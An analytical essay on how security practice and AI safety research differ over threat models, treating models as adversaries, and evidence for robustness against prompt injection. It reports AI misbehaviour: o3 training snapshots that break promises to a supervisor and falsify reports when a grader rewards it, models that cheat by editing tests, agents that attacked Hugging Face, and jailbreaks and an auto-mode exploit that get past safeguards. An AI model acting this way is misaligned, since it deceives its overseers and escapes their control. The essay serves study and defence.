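The safety engineers are more likely to misjudge likelihood. If one odd sentence in ten billion makes the assistant reveal a record, patients will almost never write it by accident, so the engineers would rate the hazard "improbable" on the grid. But an attacker who discovers the sentence will use it every time. Leveson and Thomas say that engineers can apply STPA to cybersecurity, and its steps work much the same way there. The engineers would still need someone who knows what attackers can do.

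Fixing a safety problem can create a security problem, and vice versa. If a hospital adds an emergency alert to a nurse's phone, an attacker can flood it with false alarms. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) lists several methods that combine threat modelling and hazard analysis for this reason, including STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA.

### The other meaning of "threat model"

On LessWrong, *Threat Models* defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides the story into a development model, which explains how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system causes an existential catastrophe. For example, developers might train a system that learns a slightly wrong goal, and the system might seize control to pursue that goal once it is powerful enough.

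*Threat Model Literature Review*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, collects stories of this kind and judges them by how well they help researchers choose alignment projects. *Evolution of my AI safety threat models* (2026) sorts the risks into three groups: a capable AI agent with the wrong goals, a society that gradually loses its influence to AI, and misuse of AI for cyberattacks, weapons or war.

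Most of these stories would fail Microsoft's test for a well-written threat. They describe the consequences clearly but often leave out what the system could access and which weakness it would use, so a security team cannot tell what to change.

Adam Shostack, a security practitioner who wrote a standard book on threat modelling, complains in *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that much guidance on AI risk doesn't make clear which scenario it covers. He also objects that some of it tells readers to estimate the likelihood of an attack when they may know no more than the people who wrote the guidance. *ATHI* (actor, technique, harm, impact), by the security practitioner Daniel Miessler, proposes that policymakers restate their fears about AI as threat models.

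AI safety researchers have made similar criticisms of their own field. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo says that "bioweapons" can refer to very different threat models depending on who is building them. If states are building them, they will have AI whether or not companies publish their models, so openly available models might mainly help defenders. Someone worried about other attackers might conclude the opposite. Shah also concedes that the field does not yet have compelling examples of the models he describes.

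*Practical AI Security* explains that threat modellers usually work from lists of tactics that attackers have already used. AI safety researchers can reply that nobody has such a list for AI systems more capable than their makers, and that waiting for one would be reckless if the first case could be a catastrophe.

That is a good reason for not knowing an AI system's motives or how likely it is to act on them, but a worse reason for leaving access out of a threat model. Developers who don't know a model's motives can still list which files it can read, which networks it can reach and who can shut it off. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* suggests that threat models for AI could also openly list what is unclear or incomplete. The record is also no longer quite empty, since investigators can study how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

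This disagreement is partly about words, since security practitioners use a threat model to specify what a design must withstand, while AI safety researchers use one to decide what to study. But Harriet Farlow writes in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* that the two groups are also "optimising for different threat models", because employers pay security practitioners to protect the organisation.

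### Khlaaf's argument for safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf thinks that people who study AI risk have borrowed the wrong methods. The security firm Trail of Bits announced her paper in March 2023 in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), so it predates most of today's AI agents, although one copy is dated June 2026. The firm was launching an AI risk assessment business at the time, which gave it an interest in showing that existing methods fell short.

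Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by what is in danger, as Qi and colleagues later did. Threat modelling protects the system, so she recommends the broader risk frameworks of safety engineering for harm that an AI model does to its surroundings. These frameworks can usually cover threats too, because a threat is one type of hazard.

She particularly objects to scoring AI harms with tools made for vulnerabilities, such as DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. If the hospital's assistant rated chest pain as less urgent in women, an assessor might give the flaw 10 out of 10 for damage and for reproducibility, and 5 for affected users. Exploitability and discoverability would both get 0, because they describe an attacker's work and there is no attacker. The average would be 5, a middling score for a flaw that could kill people.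 Khlaaf adds that such scores are subjective even in security, and that they rate individual vulnerabilities when the fault may lie in the whole design.

By contrast, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts security and safety risks into a single taxonomy. This need not conflict with Khlaaf's view, as long as nobody uses one score for all the risks in it.

Khlaaf also disputes the idea that an aligned system is a safe one. In engineering, a requirement states what people want a system to do, and a safety requirement limits the harm it may do while doing it. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn, while a safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake hard. Alignment researchers might answer that avoiding harm is one of the values they want AI to have.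 Khlaaf responds that even well-meant specifications lead to unforeseen harm, so someone still has to assess the risks.

She proposes assessing an AI system only for a stated set of conditions, which engineers of self-driving cars call an operational design domain. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, never a "generic" vehicle. By the same logic, an assessor could judge the hospital's assistant on English-language email from adult outpatients, but not the underlying model for every possible use. This approach is hard to reconcile with the fear that a model will act outside the conditions its developers had in mind.

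Khlaaf also admits that nobody can yet calculate likelihoods well for AI, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The hospital's figure of one missed email in a hundred, for example, might be wrong next month.

A systems safety engineer who also campaigns on existential risk from AI has complained that AI safety researchers ignore systems safety engineering. In the engineer's experience, organisations working on AI seriously doubted that its methods applied to them. Yet both fields worry about systems that follow instructions too literally, a problem AI safety researchers call specification gaming. The engineer also criticises colleagues in traditional safety work, many of whom underestimate what is new about alignment or refuse to see AI risk as a problem.

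Published research partly supports this. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) found surprisingly little work on analysing the hazards of whole AI systems, and adapted STPA for the purpose. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adapted several classical tools to advanced AI, including failure modes and effects analysis, which examines components one at a time. Khlaaf had warned against this method because it assumes that parts fail at random and at measurable rates, as hardware does, whereas software fails because of its design. Even researchers who want to borrow from safety engineering therefore disagree about which methods to use.

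### Attackers nobody had met

Some researchers in adversarial machine learning complained that their field had stopped describing realistic attackers. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences mostly studied abstract games with no link to a specific security problem. For instance, researchers worried that an attacker might subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misread it, but Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead.

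In 2023 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar complaint in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Computing gradients means using a model's inner workings to calculate which change to an input will mislead it most. In phishing pages that had fooled a commercial detector, they found tricks that took little effort, such as altered company logos. They wanted researchers to consider what an attack would cost the attacker as well as whether it was possible.

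Researchers studied all-knowing attackers because a defence that holds against them should also hold against weaker ones. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 talk, accepts that such work has a place in the study of jailbreaks. But it argues that attacks using advanced optimisation take up too much of the literature, with too little thought about whether they matter for real safety problems.

Research on AI agents now assumes much weaker attackers. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) examined 77 papers that studied threats to agents and stated the attacker's access to the model. The attacker could only query the model in 51.9 percent of these papers and needed no access to it in another 27.3 percent. Only 15.6 percent assumed full access. But the survey found that the assumed access depended on which part of the system a paper attacked, not on the attacker's resources, so Apruzzese's question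 about cost often remains open.

Recent attacks mostly support the critics. In August 2025 attackers put malware into Nx, a popular tool for building software, and the malware used victims' own AI coding assistants to search for passwords and keys. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used prompts to get around the safeguards on its model Claude and then used Claude against about thirty organisations. Neither group needed to see inside a model. Farlow's *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* lists kinds of real attack including prompt injection and malicious models uploaded to public sites, and these two do not require that either.

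The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by another company's AI agents shows why security teams shouldn't rule out a type of attacker just because nobody has encountered it. A few years earlier, a team that included such agents in its threat model would probably have had to justify the choice.

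## Whether an AI model should be treated as an adversary

To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were intruders like any others. It is less obvious whether a company should treat a model as a possible attacker while it is still building it. Some AI safety researchers, most prominently Yudkowsky, think that developers need something close to this attitude. They say that alignment calls for a "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail. Their argument has three steps:

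1. An attacker who searches for a system's rare failures makes them common.
2. A capable AI pursuing a goal searches in a similar way, and may find gaps between what its developers asked for and what they meant.
3. The design therefore has to hold in the worst case, and good average behaviour is not enough.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about attackers. Most of the quarrel is over whether a trained model resembles one.

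### Searching for rare failures

*The Security Mindset* (2008), by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals can't help noticing how to make them fail. Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding, instead of ants, a card for ordering them by mail. His friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anybody whose address he wrote on the card.

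Some readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly think about accidents, such as floods or lightning strikes, rather than attacks. He added that accidents are often far more likely, so it can be better to listen to the engineer.

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a security professional and a philanthropist, uses numbers to show the difference between random inputs and an attacker's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded, published it. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a chance of about 10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^−2300 of being a bad one. At a billion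 random inputs a second, the first failure would take around 10^2291 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input and send it immediately.

### From attackers to optimisers

The security professional in Yudkowsky's dialogue says that the "adversary" matters less than the optimisation. Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if no one intends harm. Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to be such a process.

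*AI safety mindset*, an article on LessWrong, concedes that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this a large "if". Its main example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximises the number it receives through its reward channel. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control this channel and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing the channel from them. This would not be a malfunction, since the design specifies only that the agent maximise that number.

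Schneier reached a similar view from the security side. *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) describes a simulated footballer that learned to kick the ball out of bounds, because the goalkeeper then had to leave the goal undefended to throw it back in. A robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on its back to register the bumps. Schneier also discusses the Volkswagen engineers who knowingly cheated on emissions tests by programming cars to behave differently during them. He thinks an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same trick without understanding that it was cheating.

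Schneier admitted that most of his examples came from simulations, where the rules are exact, and expected the real world's ambiguity to give some protection in the near term. A game developer commented that AIs were very good at finding holes in the rules of games, but that generalising from games to the world was a fallacy. That objection is weaker now that an agent has broken into a real company in pursuit of a benchmark score, as Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes.

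### Designing for the worst case

*AI safety mindset* uses logic to explain why security is harder than ordinary engineering. Someone building a bridge needs to find one design that stands up. Someone building a secure system needs a design that survives every attack its opponents could think of:

- Bridge: there is a design *d* such that *d* works.
- Secure system: there is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a*, *d* survives *a*.

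Engineers can confirm the first claim by building the bridge, but withstanding a hundred attacks does not confirm the second, because the next attack may succeed.

Yudkowsky thinks most programmers respond to this problem with what he calls ordinary paranoia, which means imagining an attack and blocking it. A programmer who fears that a thief will read the password file might encrypt the file and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide another, until there are seven. But all seven keys are on the same computer, and a flaw that exposes one will probably expose the others. A better solution doesn't depend on the assumption that nobody can read the file. The computer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that lets it check a password without keeping a copy.

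Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. A developer might leave a system to improve itself overnight, assuming it cannot improve very fast. Yudkowsky would have the developer drop that assumption and write code that suspends the system after a set amount of improvement, until a programmer has checked it. He would also rather let an AI use only the capabilities its operators have approved than try to list the forbidden ones. Above all, he says, developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded and then rely on barriers to make it fail.

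Meeting this standard lengthens development. Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, estimates that making a novel system robust adds at least 50 percent to development time or two years, whichever is less. It also says that if a program can't destroy anything important, its makers should probably fix bugs as they appear. The argument for designing AI for the worst case therefore depends on how bad and how permanent a failure would be. *AI safety mindset* compares AI to a space probe. NASA has no enemy trying to sabotage its probes, but it would still fix software that crashed only when seven planets lined up, because it gets one attempt.

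Some security professionals have endorsed the argument. elspood (2022), in *Security Mindset*, draws on more than twenty years of attacking and defending systems. One client asked for a test every year, and each time elspood reported the same flaw in the same web form, because the client had blocked only the specific attacks in the previous report instead of fixing the form. When developers proposed a new feature, elspood asked them for at least three "abuser stories", or ways someone might misuse it. The post concludes that aligning a very capable AI is probably several orders of magnitude harder than securing software, which the industry has not managed to do.

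elspood admits to having only intuition about how an AI catastrophe would unfold. In the comments, elspood also calls alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" and can imagine people solving it before they solve software security. So even this sympathetic practitioner offers the analogy as a source of lessons, and not as proof that the two problems are alike.

### Is there an adversary in training?

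In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the analogy between AI alignment and computer security. He argues that if a security product blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will study it until it blocks almost none. An alignment technique that gives a model good values 99 percent of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score, does not search for ways around the technique. Pope therefore considers such a technique very close to a full solution.

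Pope accepts that users attack models, but points out that ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself. He also thinks it is unreasonable to expect perfect resistance to attack. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone behave badly, and we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He would instead judge people and AIs by whether they try to avoid such situations. He adds that a security mindset would be a terrible guide to raising children.

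He also objects to the idea that optimisation produces a system with goals. Water reduces its gravitational energy by flowing downhill, but it never digs out a lakebed to get lower. He argues that a model trained to predict text likewise does not want to predict text, and does not look for creative ways to make its text more predictable.

Finally, Pope argues that neural networks are too strange for intuitions from security to apply. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network, or add together the changes from two rounds of training, and the result often still works. Swapping the steps of an encryption scheme would probably make it produce nonsense or become insecure.

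Defenders of the analogy have answers to most of these objections. A network that still works after a random change to its parts may fail on an input that somebody has chosen carefully, as the image-recognition attacks of 2014 showed. Training also doesn't need to be hostile for the argument to hold, because it searches possible models for one that scores well, and if a model that games the score does better than an honest one, the search will tend to find it. A 99 percent success rate is also less reassuring when the failures are catastrophic. If developers used Pope's technique on 100 models and the results were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

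Pope grants that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he argues that it doesn't exist yet, so it cannot interfere with the research meant to prevent it. He and Yudkowsky both want to avoid creating a hostile AI, but they disagree about how hard that is.

Other critics think evidence should settle this question, and that Yudkowsky has too little of it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that he and his co-author Nate Soares support their case with parables and analogies. That is a fair criticism of the dialogues, which illustrate the claim that a capable AI will exploit gaps in its instructions but cannot show that the claim is true.

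### Evidence from one training run

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, have since looked for direct evidence (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They studied reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here can simply mean stored information that affects what the model does.

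Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers act the same way when the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues used a language model to write thousands of fictional news articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and act accordingly.

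Their basic measure is the difference between the two copies. If *R* is how often a copy shows some behaviour, the gap is

*R*(grader favours it, leadership opposes it) − *R*(grader opposes it, leadership favours it).

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

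The team then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in a single training run without safety training. The first tests concerned trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences among the other three changed much less.

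Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

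The late snapshot was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it received the documents. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one point of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other.

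The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. Training on fictional documents may also have changed the models in ways the team did not intend. These snapshots had no safety training, so the figures don't measure how often the released o3 would break a promise.

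The results still count against Pope's comparison with water because the late snapshot, unlike water, changed its behavior when it had new information about rewards. No attacker had to interfere with its training to cause this. Pope may be right about models trained only to predict text, his main example, but wrong about models trained to get results.

But when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late snapshot kept its promise 91 percent of the time. It behaved more like an employee working for a bonus than a spy. Højmark and colleagues note that some models might seek reward to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. Those models would be closer to spies, but the method used cannot distinguish them from models that seek reward for its own sake.

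### Software that does what it was set to do

Many people in security dislike talk of what an AI wants. In a comment on Schneier's 2021 essay, antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev wrote that a neural network does not reason and "just finds hidden patterns". Trent (2026) says in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience* that an AI described as rogue is doing exactly what someone told it or allowed it to do. He compares it to a navigation system whose only goal is to save time, which might send a driver through a park.

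Yudkowsky could accept that example without changing his argument. AIXI also does exactly what its design specifies, and Schneier wrote that he was not assuming evil intent. Trent says that the path an AI finds often violates the spirit of what its user intended, which is also the second step of the argument. To this extent, the two sides describe the same behaviour and disagree only about whether to call it adversarial.

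The two groups differ over what to repair. Someone who sees software using the permissions it had will tighten those permissions, while someone who sees a model pursuing the wrong goal will also want to change its training. Commentators on the July 2026 incident divided in this way. The Cloud Security Alliance stressed that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test, while Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* called the incident a textbook case of an AI pursuing success in unintended ways.

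The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) raises a different problem in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*. He argues that calling agents rogue credits software with desires and lets companies like OpenAI escape blame for failing to restrict it. A company that describes its own product as an adversary can sound like the victim. But a company that plans for its model to misbehave is still responsible if it does, just as a bank that installs cameras is still responsible if a cashier steals.

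### The model as an insider

The closest concept in security is the insider threat, an employee, contractor or other person who has legitimate access and causes harm with it. The harm may be deliberate or accidental, so a security team can plan for insiders without first determining their motives. "Insider" describes an AI agent working inside a company better than "outside attacker" does. Schuett (2026) makes the comparison in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, arguing that traditional security controls are not enough because agents can improvise while using legitimate credentials. Research on AI control also starts by assuming that a model may be untrustworthy.

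The access controls used in insider security carry over well to AI models. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access that its job requires. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a security blog, recommends checking an AI's identity, environment and behaviour before granting it access for a single task, then revoking that access immediately afterwards. The hospital's email assistant could get access to a patient's record when that patient writes in, and lose it once the reply has gone out. This would limit the damage whether the assistant misbehaved because of a hidden instruction, a fault in its training or something like a motive.

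Measures that depend on knowing a person's character work less well for AI models. An employer can ask for references and check for a criminal record, but a newly trained model has no history outside its developer's tests. Good results in those tests may show only that the model behaves well when there are signs that a grader will reward good behaviour. The hospital would also have to repeat the check whenever the developer released a new version, since an update can change how the assistant behaves.

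It is also doubtful that deterrence would work on a model. Most employees don't want to lose their jobs or go to prison, but one of Schneier's readers asked in 2021 how anyone would punish an AI. A developer can retrain a model or shut it down, though whether that prospect affects the model's behaviour depends on its goals. If it has a goal to protect, the threat could give it a reason to hide what it is doing.

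Employers also usually deal with insiders one at a time. If one clerk in a hundred is dishonest, the other 99 can go on working and may report the culprit. A hospital that runs a hundred copies of one model might find the same flaw in all of them. Many organisations have a second employee approve large payments, assuming that two people are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for that employee because it may have the same flaw as the first. Using a different model would help, but *AI safety mindset* warns that very capable AIs might learn to cooperate with each other against their supervisors.

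In other respects, a model is easier to investigate than a person. Its developer can save a copy from every stage of training, put each copy in the same situation hundreds of times, and change what it believes about its rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

Yudkowsky would still rank insider controls as a second line of defence. He accepts the layered defences that security practitioners favour, but wants the main one to be enough on its own. For a very capable AI, that means building a system that would do no harm even if every restriction on it failed.

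## What counts as evidence that a system is safe or secure

Security practitioners and machine learning researchers look for different evidence that a system will hold up in the worst case, so they can read the same result in opposite ways. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 leading models by prompt injection. Of these attempts, 8,648 worked, or about 3 percent. Every model was hijacked at least once, and success rates ran from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A machine learning researcher would probably start with those rates, whereas a security practitioner would start with the fact that attacks succeeded against all 13 models.

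### One exploit or a rate

In vulnerability research, one reproducible exploit is enough to prove that a system is broken. If an outsider opens a patient's file on a hospital's website, the hospital can't reply that the site refuses 99.9 percent of such requests. Practitioners may still argue about how severe the flaw is, but not about whether it exists. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) put the burden of proof on the defender, since one working attack refutes a claim of security.

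Machine learning researchers usually run a model on a set of test cases and report how often it fails, with an error bar showing how much that rate might vary between samples. AI safety researchers largely inherited this practice. It makes sense for systems that learn from data, because they always make some mistakes and one more failure proves little. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that when a model behaves oddly, a defender often can't tell whether the input is just unfamiliar or part of an attack.

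Researchers can also use rates to compare models, which they can't do with a single exploit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives defence against real attackers as one reason to measure how well a model resists attack. Another is to track progress in machine learning, since a model can be very accurate and still easy to fool.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the hospital tries 3,000 attacks on its email assistant and none succeeds. If each attack independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians set this to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

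(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This shortcut is called the rule of three. With 3,000 attempts, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent.

An attack success rate of 0.1 percent would look excellent in a machine learning paper, but at that rate an attacker with 1,000 tries has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. With 3,000 tries, the chance is 95 percent. The hospital's clean test therefore can't rule out that an attacker who tries as often as its testers did will almost certainly get in. To be 95 percent confident that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 1 percent chance, the hospital would need about 300,000 test attacks without a single success.

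Even this calculation overstates the strength of the defence, because a real attacker learns from each failure and changes approach instead of continuing to draw from the same pool of attacks as the testers.

It also assumes that each successful attack is independent of the others, but a general jailbreak can work repeatedly on every copy of a model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same assistant, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a break-in this year. On average, one hospital will have a break-in, whether or not the break-ins are independent. The chance that all 1,000 will have one is practically zero if the break-ins are independent, but 0.1 percent if they all depend on whether someone discovers one jailbreak. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites one such jailbreak, a short phrase that overrode the standing instructions of OpenAI's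 leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

### A clean score and an exploit

Anthropic and its critics argued over evidence of this kind in August 2026, when the company was making "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, an automated classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions, so users don't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside firm tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the company's latest models.

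Zero successes in 720 attempts puts the success rate below about 0.4 percent by the rule of three. But the ten tries at each scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4 percent. The same models let through an average of only 0.09 percent of attacks with no safeguards switched on. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce no successes about half the time, so the result is weak evidence that auto mode itself helped. The firm had also tuned its attacks against an older model, and nobody had adapted them to the models in the test.

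Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote the next day that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80 percent of the time.

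A reader objected that the exploit was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions by mistake, and Willison agreed. The exploit could still run an attacker's code on a user's computer, but it doesn't contradict the 720 clean attempts. The firm had not been testing this kind of attack, and a rate covers only the attacks that were tested.

Willison had been just as cautious in June, when 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of one man's AI assistant by email and every attempt failed. He was surprised and took this as a sign that the companies' training was making such attacks much harder. But he wrote that the result gave "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated approach, and he still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

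### When the rate is the right measure

The failure rate is the right measure when nobody is searching for failures. If a million ordinary users each ask a model one question and it gets 1 percent of the answers badly wrong, 10,000 people get a bad answer. A new version that gets 0.1 percent badly wrong reduces that to 1,000. Anyone can still find a failure in the new version, but a practitioner who called both versions broken for that reason would be ignoring most of what matters to users.

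Anthropic's evidence on ordinary use is of this type, and it is more convincing than the 720 attacks. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Outside the study, users approve 97 percent of the requests they see. Nobody in the study was trying to outwit the classifier, so it is fair to conclude that auto mode would stop about 750 more dangerous commands in every 1,000 than users would.

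Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that 11 percent of the commands still got past it. Anthropic says the system "does not eliminate risk" and advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### How defences fared against adaptive attacks

Researchers in adversarial machine learning learned early that a good score on a fixed test can be misleading. Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Seven relied on an effect that hid the information standard attacks use to find a model's mistakes, without removing the mistakes. The team broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. Tested on their own, the six left their classifiers with an accuracy of between 0 and 9 percent. The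 other two defences trained the classifier on attacks, and the better one kept an accuracy of 47 percent.

Seven years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

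The table gives some of the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Model Armor, a commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
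| PIGuard, a program that detects injections | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best but reduced the agent's usefulness by nearly half. The fixed attack was a poor test of vulnerability even without a defence. It never worked on another model, GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios.

Nasr and his co-authors picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their figures therefore show whether an attacker can break a defence, not how much effort it takes. The automated search rarely needed many tries, however. Where it succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

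The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked defended and undefended models. The contestants beat all 40 challenges. On some challenges, only about 0.2 percent of submissions worked, partly because many contestants were beginners. A researcher who averaged over submissions would have called those systems robust, even though people had broken them. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69 percent.

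Nasr and his co-authors conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The harder the testers tried to break the defence, the stronger the evidence from their failure. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist prompt injection, applies this standard to its own results. An adaptive attack on the trained agent failed because the attacking program never received any signal to learn from, so the paper does not count the result as evidence and claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

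In later tests, fixed attacks also made defences look stronger than they were, though the gap was not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attack on each of several defences for a small model. The average success rate was 21.7 percent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) warns that a defence can score well because the model it protects already resists the attack. A fixed attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked only 0.3 percent of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would look nearly perfect.

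Fixed tests can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested two defences on a small model, using 300 harmful requests. On fixed prompts, attacks succeeded 8 percent of the time against the first defence and 7 percent against the second, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.64). Against an adaptive attacker, the rates were 16.3 percent for the first and 31.3 percent for the second. The statistics for the fixed test were sound, but a developer who relied on them might have chosen the second defence, which the adaptive attacker beat nearly twice as often.

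Machine learning researchers increasingly accept the security practitioners' standard. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible claims about the safety of language models. The models have also become harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks people had devised in a public contest worked less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

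Kurakin and his colleagues at Google DeepMind then used teams of AI agents to attack the models. The agents found ways through even the most robust models, and every model held up less well against more capable agents. The team had switched off the protections that Google adds around its Gemini models, so the results apply only to the models themselves. They still suggest that a test result can become outdated even when the system hasn't changed, because attackers improve.

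### Why language models are harder to score

An image classifier's answer is plainly right or wrong, but somebody has to decide whether a jailbroken model's answer was harmful. Researchers usually give this job to another language model, which Rando and colleagues think causes several problems. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the model. And if a defence filters answers much as the judge does, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses.

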